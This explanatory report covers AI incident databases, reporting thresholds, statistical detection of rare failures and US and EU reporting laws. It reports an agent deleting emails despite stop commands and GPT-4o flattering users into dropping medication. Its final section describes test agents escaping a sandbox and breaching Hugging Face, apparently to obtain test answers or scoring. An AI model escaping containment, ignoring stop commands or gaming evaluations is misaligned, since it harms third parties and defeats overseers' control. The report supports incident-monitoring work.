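# Reporting Thresholds in AI Incident Databases and the Detection of Rare Failures

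## What AI incident databases collect, and what drug safety surveillance can teach them

An AI incident database is a collection of reports about AI systems that have caused harm, nearly caused it or behaved dangerously. Entries include robotaxis that drive into floodwater, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and legal briefs that cite invented cases. Researchers, companies and governments keep these databases to learn from a failure before it recurs, a practice borrowed from older industries. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018, following the example of aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures.

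*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues that developers' testing before release is not enough, because the most serious risks often appear only in real use. It adds that private companies hold most of the information about that use.

The word *incident* has no settled meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it for any event that harmed someone or could have, and calls the event a *near miss* if no harm followed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses *incident* only for actual harm and calls potential harm a *hazard*. The broader definition is better for early detection because an investigator can learn nearly as much about a system from a harmless failure as from a harmful one. A *failure mode* is a distinct way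 a system can go wrong, and it may cause one incident or ten thousand.

Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database involves OpenClaw, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on a user's accounts). In February 2026 the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case among the records that the database added between May and July, more than two months after the event.

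Suppose this failure occurs in one run in 100,000 and people run such agents a million times a day. It then happens ten times a day, or 300 times a month. Each affected user sees it once. Most restore the messages from the trash folder and carry on, a few complain to whoever sold them the product, and perhaps one posts about it. None of the 300 has any reason to suspect that it happened to others, and each seller hears only from its own customers. The pattern exists within the first week, but people can detect it only if enough reports reach the same place in a form that lets someone match them.

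### Who keeps the records

The best-known collections are public catalogues that draw mostly on the news. Human editors run the AI Incident Database. Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three months, where Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, had counted just over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. (One incident can gather many reports.)

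The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is largely automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else, keeping about ten out of roughly 1,000 a day. The monitor showed about 19,140 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 17,629 two months earlier. It was in fact growing by some 24 a day, compared with fewer than two a day for the AI Incident Database.

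A smaller catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. It had more than 1,000 entries according to an old, undated description that beSpacific reposted, so that figure is best treated as a minimum.

These sizes are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists, 52 concern scams and impersonation or political influence campaigns, where the AI system usually did what its user wanted. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the group that includes the email case. Atherton also warns against reading the clusters as frequencies. A run of entries from Kosovo, for example, exists because Atherton searched Kosovan coverage and worked backwards. For 17 November 2026, the OECD's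 monitor listed at least eight separate entries about AI cheating in South Korean exams, and it classed a security company's prize contest for tricking an AI agent as a hazard.

Entries may also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts covering many people, so the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances. They point out that any raw count combines the effects of how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often that use causes harm.

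A different design collects individual reports about one named system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. People who use the system, or whom it affects, report their experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. A hospital could do this for the software that writes up its doctors' appointments. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI, but they describe one that arose by accident.

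In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained on Twitter that it had become absurdly flattering, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts brought the complaints together, and by 29 April OpenAI had withdrawn the change. At around the same time, threads on Reddit described people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had ended in "spiritual delusions", in many cases after weeks. Magazines and newspapers reported these stories, but no comparable public correction followed. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because Reddit's format presents such cases as personal stories, though they also acknowledge the more obvious explanation that a rollback could not fix the delusions. Either way, the quick response went to a failure that affected nearly everybody and was easy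 to joke about, and rare failures lack both features.

Governments hold the remaining collection in confidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", and laws in California and, from 2027, New York require a few frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". These categories are narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues note that none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Most other AI use worldwide is not subject to any such reporting duty.

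### From an event to a pattern

All these collections depend on the same series of steps. Someone notices an event, judges it worth reporting and sends a report. A database accepts the report, a coder (a person or a language model) classifies it, and an analyst compares it with others. Events can be lost at each step, and the fraction that gets through all the steps is the product of the fractions that get through each one. The table shows this for the month of 300 email deletions, using invented fractions, first under a rule that counts only actual harm and then under a rule that also counts near misses.

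| Link in the chain | What can stop the event here | Left if only harm counts | Left if near misses count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | | 300 | 300 |
| Someone notices | The user never sees that messages are missing | 200 | 200 |
| That person judges it reportable | The messages came back from the trash | 20 | 200 |
| That person reports it | No form, no time, fear of a lawsuit | 2 | 20 |
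| A database accepts it | Too little detail | 1 | 10 |
| A coder classifies it correctly | The entry reads "lost data" and omits the ignored command | 0 or 1 | 5 |
| An analyst compares it with others | Nobody has the job | 0 or 1 | 5 |

A *reporting threshold* is the set of conditions an event must meet before someone has to report it or a database will accept it. It applies at the third link, when the reporter judges whether the event qualifies, and at the fifth, when the database decides whether to include it. It also affects earlier links. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor, so a company that does not have to report near misses has less reason to look for them.

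Training, better forms and reminders can reduce the other losses, but they cannot recover a class of event that the rule leaves out, which is the main reason to care about thresholds. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the wide rule, though. Its figures depend on people reporting a near miss as readily as a loss, which is doubtful, and they omit the unrelated near misses that somebody would have to read. The benefit is also uncertain because some disasters could occur without earlier, less severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) says only that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents".

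Aviation has long distinguished accidents from incidents, which the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes as cases where the risk of an accident rose substantially. A cockpit fire that burns a crew member is an accident, while a small one that the crew quickly puts out is an incident. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

Incidents are also lost at the other steps. Automated monitoring misses some of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It is also hard to judge an event without seeing others. Dai and colleagues describe research in which users were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm, especially when they didn't know what others had experienced.

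Companies are often best placed to report incidents but have good reason not to. McGregor, whose database depends on others being willing to share, explains that a company's candid internal record of harms may be used as evidence against it in court. Reporting can still be nearly complete where institutions support it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, which receives reports through one main channel and at least ten others.

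Even a full database won't reveal patterns unless someone analyses its reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints in bulk found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation based on the complaints as a whole. They contrast this with VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination, whose staff look for events that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine.

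### Thalidomide and the spontaneous report

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries came to prescribe it for morning sickness. By 1959 babies in Germany were being born with phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs. No one publicly linked the malformation to the drug until 1961, when William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, suggested the connection in a letter to *The Lancet* and a German doctor named Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives an estimate of 12,000 affected infants, of whom 40% died.

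*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that malformations normally occurred in about 1.5% of births, but in as many as 20% among women who had taken thalidomide. That increase was large enough for a single doctor, McBride, to notice in his own practice. If the drug had instead raised the rate of a common complaint by a tenth, no single doctor would have noticed, and there was no system for combining the observations of many doctors.

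Governments then set up national centres to collect drug safety reports. The World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme with ten countries in 1968, and it had grown to 165 countries by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. The national centres send their reports to a shared database, VigiBase, which held more than 28 million reports as of 2022, according to *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders' Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination*.

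Drug safety surveillance starts with *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, pharmacists or patients submit when they suspect that a drug caused a problem, without anyone having searched for the case. Analysts look for a *signal*, a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or changed risk and calls for investigation. Proof has to come from elsewhere, usually from a study that follows people who took the drug and people who did not.

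Regulators know that most drug safety databases miss many reactions. *Pharmacovigilance*, a review centred on Oman's system, names underreporting as a limitation but still calls the reports crucial for generating hypotheses. This is partly because trials are too small to detect rare reactions. A trial with 3,000 patients will most likely contain no case of a reaction that affects one person in 100,000, while a spontaneous reporting system in principle covers everyone who takes the drug, from the first day of sale. A pattern can also remain visible even when most reactions go unreported. If doctors report only one reaction in twenty, but do so about equally for all drugs, a drug with an unusual excess of liver failure still stands out. The comparison can mislead when underreporting is uneven, so regulators investigate a signal rather than banning the drug immediately.

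Doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in individual patients who had received Covid-19 vaccines, and it looked like a problem for recipients in general. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the raised risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start. That breakdown was possible only because the VAERS form collected those details.

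### Where AI systems differ from drugs

A tablet of a given drug and dose contains the same compound from year to year, but an AI model can change while keeping its name. GPT-4o changed twice in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version that flattered users and then withdrew it. An analyst who groups reports under "GPT-4o" combines systems that behaved differently, which can hide a failure that lasted only a week. Developers know when they updated a model, but outsiders often have to guess the dates from the complaints.

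The same model may also answer customers for an airline, summarise records for a clinic and run the email agent, with different instructions, tools and permissions in each product. A presentation by Carnegie Mellon University (2026) at a US government workshop on AI incidents stressed how closely behaviour depends on this context. A failure may therefore come from the model, the product or the combination of the two. The evidence is scattered, and Sidhu and colleagues list partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers among those who may each hold part of it. Drug safety surveillance faces a similar difficulty because drugs interact with other drugs and with illnesses, but a patient's doctor can usually list what the patient takes.

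The victim of an AI failure often cannot name the system involved. A medicine's name is on the box, but a customer talking to a company's assistant may not know whose model is replying, and the target of a scam is even less likely to know. The AI Incident Database has a standing category for "unknown generative AI tools", which includes a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting an investment scheme. Such reports can reveal a kind of harm, but they cannot show that one model produces it more than others do.

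Some failures never reach customers. Before a drug goes on sale, the people exposed to it are mostly trial participants, whom doctors monitor closely for harm. AI developers use their own systems inside the company, where an agent may have access to valuable data and only employees or automated logs can record a failure. In March 2026, according to incident 1471 in the AI Incident Database, an internal agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it. That case reached the news. A similar failure that never became public would be missing from every public catalogue, and no outside user could report it because the system was used only within the firm.

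## Calculating how long a rare failure stays unseen

The losses between an event and a database entry determine how long a failure can continue before anyone sees a pattern. A short formula gives a usable estimate of the delay:

reports per week = uses per week × failure rate × *s* × *q*

The failure rate is the fraction of uses in which a particular failure mode occurs. A share *s* of those failures meets the reporting threshold. The *reporting probability*, *q*, is the chance that someone notices and reports a failure that meets the threshold.

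Drug safety researchers have long used models of this kind. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting* (1992), Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues calculated the chance that a reporting system would receive even one report of a new drug reaction, and the chance that analysts could then rule out coincidence. Both were generally low. They concluded that when spontaneous reports reveal a new risk, the link between the drug and the reaction is probably strong.

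Suppose people use an AI agent for 100 million sessions a week, and a particular failure occurs in one session in 10 million, or ten times a week. If 1% of these failures cause harm and people report one in ten of the harmful ones, a database that accepts only reports of harm receives 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 reports a week, or about one every two years. If the database also accepts near misses, perhaps half of the failures qualify, but people report only one in twenty of those that qualify. The database then receives 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 reports a week, or one every four weeks.

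These inputs are hypothetical. The failure is much rarer than those developers routinely measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, hundreds of times the rate assumed here.

The example uses a higher *q* for harm than for near misses because people notice and report dramatic events more readily. Mengesha and colleagues judge sudden, dramatic harm to an individual more likely to enter a public database than slow or diffuse harm. Even serious harm can escape automated monitoring, though. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 verifiable public AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of them, so people discovered the problem through audits, manual review or users' complaints. The sample consists of incidents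 with documented harm, so it excludes failures that nobody noticed.

### The wait for the third report

Reports arrive at irregular intervals. The *Poisson distribution* describes how many events happen in a given period when they occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the average number is *m*, the chance of exactly *n* events is e^(−m) × m^n / n!, where e is about 2.718. The chance of no events is therefore e^(−m).

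If each event independently has the same chance of becoming a report, the reports also follow a Poisson pattern, at a lower rate. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) proves the equivalent result for AI agents: the failures that get past an imperfect check still form a Poisson process, thinned by the check's detection probability. For incident reports, the thinning factor is *s* × *q*.

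If λ is the average number of reports a week, the chance of having received none after *t* weeks is e^(−λt). The area under this curve is the mean wait for the first report, 1/λ. The wait for each later report doesn't depend on when the earlier ones arrived and has the same mean, so the mean wait for the *k*-th report is *k*/λ.

A single report may be a mistake or a coincidence, so analysts usually wait for several. Three is a common minimum in drug safety. *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane and Anthracyclines*, a study of cancer drugs, lists four standard tests for a signal, all requiring at least three reports. With *k* = 3, the two rules compare as follows.

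| | Harm only | Near misses included |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events above the threshold (*s*) | 1% | 50% |
| Reporting probability (*q*) | 10% | 5% |
| Reports per week | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Mean wait for three reports | 300 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Mean number of events by then | 3,000 | 120 |
| Chance of no report in 26 weeks | 77% | 0.15% |
| Chance of three or more reports in 26 weeks | 0.24% | 96% |

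Under the harm-only rule, the third report takes nearly six years to arrive on average. Actual waits vary widely under both rules. With near misses included, the third report has an even chance of arriving within 11 weeks and about a 5% chance of taking more than 25. Under the harm-only rule, it has only a 5% chance of arriving within 82 weeks, or about a year and a half.

### Events before detection

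Each event has a chance *s* × *q* of becoming a report, so it takes 1/(*s*·*q*) events on average to produce one report, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to roll a six. The *k*-th report arrives after about *k*/(*s*·*q*) events, which gives the 3,000 and 120 in the table.

That expression doesn't include the volume of use or the failure rate. If the agent were ten times as popular, the near-miss database would receive its third report in little more than a week, but 120 events would still have happened by then. For a product with a hundredth of the agent's current use, the third report would take 1,200 weeks to arrive, and its makers would probably have replaced the product several times by then.

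More people are also harmed before the third report under the harm-only rule. One event in a hundred does harm in this example, so the number is about 30, compared with one or two when near misses count. This difference is the best argument for a low threshold, and it does not require people to report near misses diligently. If they still reported one harmful event in ten but never reported a near miss, the average *q* under the wider rule would fall to 0.2% and the wait would return to 300 weeks, the same as under the harm-only rule.

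The model assumes that reports arrive instantly, so it underestimates how long a failure stays unseen in the public catalogues. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. At ten events a week, that delay adds about 240 events, twice the number needed under the near-miss rule. Unlike *k*/(*s*·*q*), this part of the total grows with use, and at ten times the volume it would be about 2,400. For a widely used product, a slow database may therefore let more events occur before detection than a high threshold does.

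### What silence proves

After half a year without a report, a developer might reasonably want to say that the failure does not exist or is extremely rare. The standard statistical tool for this is the *rule of three*, which says that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule follows from the Poisson formula, in which the chance of seeing no events when *m* are expected is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

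The rule assumes that someone would have seen the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a claim of zero harm to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients it covered. In a reporting system, *s* and *q* measure this thoroughness. Over *N* uses, the expected number of reports is *N* × failure rate × *s* × *q*, and an absence of reports shows only that this number is probably below 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/(*N*·*s*·*q*) rather than 3/*N*.

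In 26 weeks the agent runs 2.6 billion sessions. Someone who assumed that no reports meant no failures would put the failure rate below one in 870 million, when the true rate is one in 10 million. The corrected bound under the harm-only rule is about one in 870,000, which would allow 115 failures a week. With near misses included, the bound is one in 22 million, so an absence of reports under that rule would be evidence against a failure as common as the one in the example. Half a year without reports therefore supports quite different conclusions under the two rules, and it supports no conclusion if nobody has any idea of *q*. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary, where an absence of reports means more when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have.

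Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of an infection. In the usual procedure, described in a review of methods by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), investigators choose a low "design prevalence" and estimate the probability that their surveillance would have found the infection if it were present at that level. They call this probability the sensitivity of surveillance. For a failure rate of one in 10 million, the harm-only rule has a sensitivity of 23% over 26 weeks (the complement of the 77% in the table), while the near-miss rule has 99.85%. After 26 weeks without a report under the harm-only rule, someone who was initially 50% confident that the agent did not have this failure could raise their confidence only to 56%.

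The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% upper bounds, which analysts adopt to be conservative, can backfire in later calculations. Adding the bounds for 50 failures that had never occurred, for example, would give a large total risk that reflected only a lack of data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar paradox in drug labelling, where the rule can assign an unobserved reaction a frequency higher than its true one.

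All these figures assume that events are independent. Suppose instead that the failures cluster in companies that run many agents, with 20 events in each company, and that one manager in each company decides whether to report all 20 or none. The 260 events of a half-year then provide only 13 independent chances of a report, and under the near-miss rule the chance that no event is reported rises from 0.15% to 72%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises the same concern about long runs of successful software tests, which may occur because the inputs were all easy or because the checker misses true failures.

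In testing before release, by contrast, testers can inspect every output, so *s* and *q* may be close to 1, but *N* is small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle each day. Williams and colleagues used a much larger sample of about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in it at least ten times, and calculated that they could then detect rates down to 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The example's failure would appear 0.07 times on average in a sample of that size. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

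The product *N*·*s*·*q* is roughly the number of uses that somebody has in effect inspected for this failure, so it can be used to compare reporting with testing. Half a year of harm-only reporting on 2.6 billion sessions is equivalent to inspecting 2.6 million sessions, which a large developer could match with a big simulation. Including near misses raises the figure to 65 million.

Some methods get more information from a test of a given size. Jones and colleagues sample a model's answers to each query many times and measure how likely the query is to produce a bad one. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to larger deployments. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. However, the method is less useful for new kinds of failure,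 because someone must already have named the behaviour.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) put an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain any failure mode that testers have not yet seen. A tester draws tasks from the expected pattern of use and records whether each output is a failure and, if so, whether the failure is of a new kind. The bound falls as outputs without new kinds of failure accumulate, and it remains valid however often the tester checks it before deciding to stop. Developers can use this method, but it cannot be applied to a database that receives only failures, because the calculation also requires a record of successful runs.

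### The cost of unrelated reports

The calculation so far assumes that every report concerns the same failure. In practice, a database that accepts near misses under a heading such as "agent deleted data" will also receive reports of users who clicked the wrong button, software that failed to synchronise and agents that did exactly what someone had carelessly asked. A wider definition can admit far more of these reports than reports of the failure an analyst is looking for. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted failures under three nested definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful outputs and the broadest also including failures to refuse and gibberish. In its tests, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs were gibberish, which only the broadest definition counted as failures.

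When unrelated reports are very rare, they barely matter. Suppose the harm-only database receives one every 1,000 weeks on average. The chance that three or more would arrive by coincidence in 300 weeks is about 0.4%, so three reports are good evidence of a real problem. *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting* (Bégaud and colleagues, 1994) found the same for drugs. It calculated how many reports of a reaction could arise by coincidence, given the reaction's background risk, the number of patients and the proportion of cases reported. In most situations the maximum was between one and three, and for rare diseases the paper treated more than three as a strong warning.

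A steady flow of unrelated reports changes the calculation, because the analyst must now find an excess over an expected number. If *b* unrelated reports arrive each week, about *b*·*T* will have arrived after *T* weeks, and chance alone will typically move that count up or down by its square root, √(*b*·*T*). The failure adds λ·*T* reports. Suppose the analyst wants the excess to be three times the typical random variation, a common standard for ruling out chance. Then λ·*T* must reach 3√(*b*·*T*), which gives

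*T* = 9*b*/λ²

At that point the analyst has about a 50% chance of having detected the failure. The time needed is proportional to the background and inversely proportional to the square of the signal. A failure half as common therefore takes four times as long to find, compared with twice as long in a database with negligible background.

The lower threshold therefore helps only if it lets in few enough unrelated reports. With near misses included, the failure still contributes 0.25 reports a week. If one unrelated report arrives each week, detection takes 9 × 1/0.0625 = 144 weeks, much longer than the 12 weeks calculated earlier but half as long as under the harm-only rule. If five arrive each week, detection takes 720 weeks, nearly 14 years, which is longer than under the harm-only rule. The two rules take the same time at about two unrelated reports a week.

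The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the background rate and that it stays constant. With five unrelated reports a week, a 5% rise in the background would produce as many extra reports as the failure itself. Waiting longer averages out random variation but not a lasting shift like this, and such shifts are common. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) lists media coverage and duplicate reports among the things that inflate drug safety data. Growth in users would have the same effect on an AI database, which is one reason analysts need usage data.

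A lower threshold does this damage only if the new reports get mixed with the old ones. An analyst who can still count the harmful events separately loses only the time it takes to read the rest. More specific coding helps further. Suppose the database records whether the agent ignored a command to stop, and only one in 50 unrelated reports has that feature. Counting only the reports with that feature cuts the background from five a week to 0.1 and leaves the signal at 0.25.

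The formula then gives 14 weeks, but it is no longer reliable because it treats the count as a smooth bell curve. When an analyst expects only one or two unrelated reports, the real distribution is lopsided and takes only whole-number values. An exact Poisson calculation to the same standard gives about 25 weeks. With no background reports at all, the formula would give a wait of zero, although the first report alone takes four weeks on average. When the background is this low, the analyst should go back to counting reports and use *k*/λ.

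## Setting the severity threshold

In the calculation above, *s* was the share of failures that qualify for a report. For the largest AI developers, statutes now set much of *s*, mostly through a *severity threshold*, which defines a reportable event by how much harm it did. Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws over the following year.

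The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that some general laws apply to AI companies. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no breach and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

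### The definition that three states share

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

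The three laws also share a definition of a *critical safety incident*. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
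- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

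These definitions leave out events that most people would call serious. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it to California unless someone was physically hurt as a result. The developer also would not have to report that operators had been unable to shut down an agent for a week, if the agent injured nobody and did not deceive the developer. If a user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the developer has to report the death only if the conversation amounted to "loss of control" of the model, a term that the laws do not define.

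Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and an event must meet several conditions to qualify. The model must have deceived its developer, so lying to a customer is not enough, and it must have done so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception that a test was designed to provoke is exempt. This is sensible, because researchers provoke deception deliberately, and a developer that had to report every time they succeeded might stop running such tests. The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply, because the developer must judge how much a harmless event has changed the chance of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

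SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition in the part that protects employees who raise concerns, where theft of model weights counts if it leads to either injury or property damage. California's legislators therefore had a broader definition available and did not use it for developers' own duty to report.

The laws differ more on timing. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A short deadline helps emergency services,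 but it doesn't apply to events outside the definition of a reportable incident.

The reports can be very brief. California's form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not cover how often the behaviour occurred or how many runs the developer checked. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report in both states but do not face these penalties.

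### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. *High-risk systems* are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing or medical devices. Under Article 73, their providers must report a *serious incident*, which the law firm Freshfields describes as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists them: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

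Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or for a *widespread infringement*, a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, gives broad examples of a malfunction. According to the law firm Hunton, they include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A provider therefore has to look for a wide range of events but report only the few that lead to one of the listed harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that this is odd for a law organised around risk, because a risk is a possible harm and the Act defines a serious incident as a harm that has already occurred.

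Article 55 covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The Act sets no deadline in days. It defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, not models, which makes the term awkward to apply to a model still in testing. The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the Article 55 duty.

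A voluntary Code of Practice fills some of the gap. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI, agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten and the other listed harms within 15. The cybersecurity commitment matters most for early detection because a breach can qualify even if none of the harms listed in the Act occurs.

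The two duties also have different timetables. The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Article 73 was also due to apply from August 2026. A provisional agreement in May 2026 delayed several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028, according to the news site TechStory.

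| Rule | Normal deadline | What starts the clock | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Same |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days | Awareness of the incident | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
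| EU, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code |

### The Hugging Face breach

The people who drafted these definitions apparently did not foresee what happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and on a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the internet.

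The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody appears to have told them to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote later that month, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's agreement and found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Its view of their aim was slightly different: they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

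Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, and it later published a technical report. Outsiders had no public sign of the attack before Hugging Face disclosed it, and a less watchful victim might never have noticed it.

In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The three categories that require actual harm were easy to rule out because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The deception category was harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, examined its conditions in July and found each of them uncertain.

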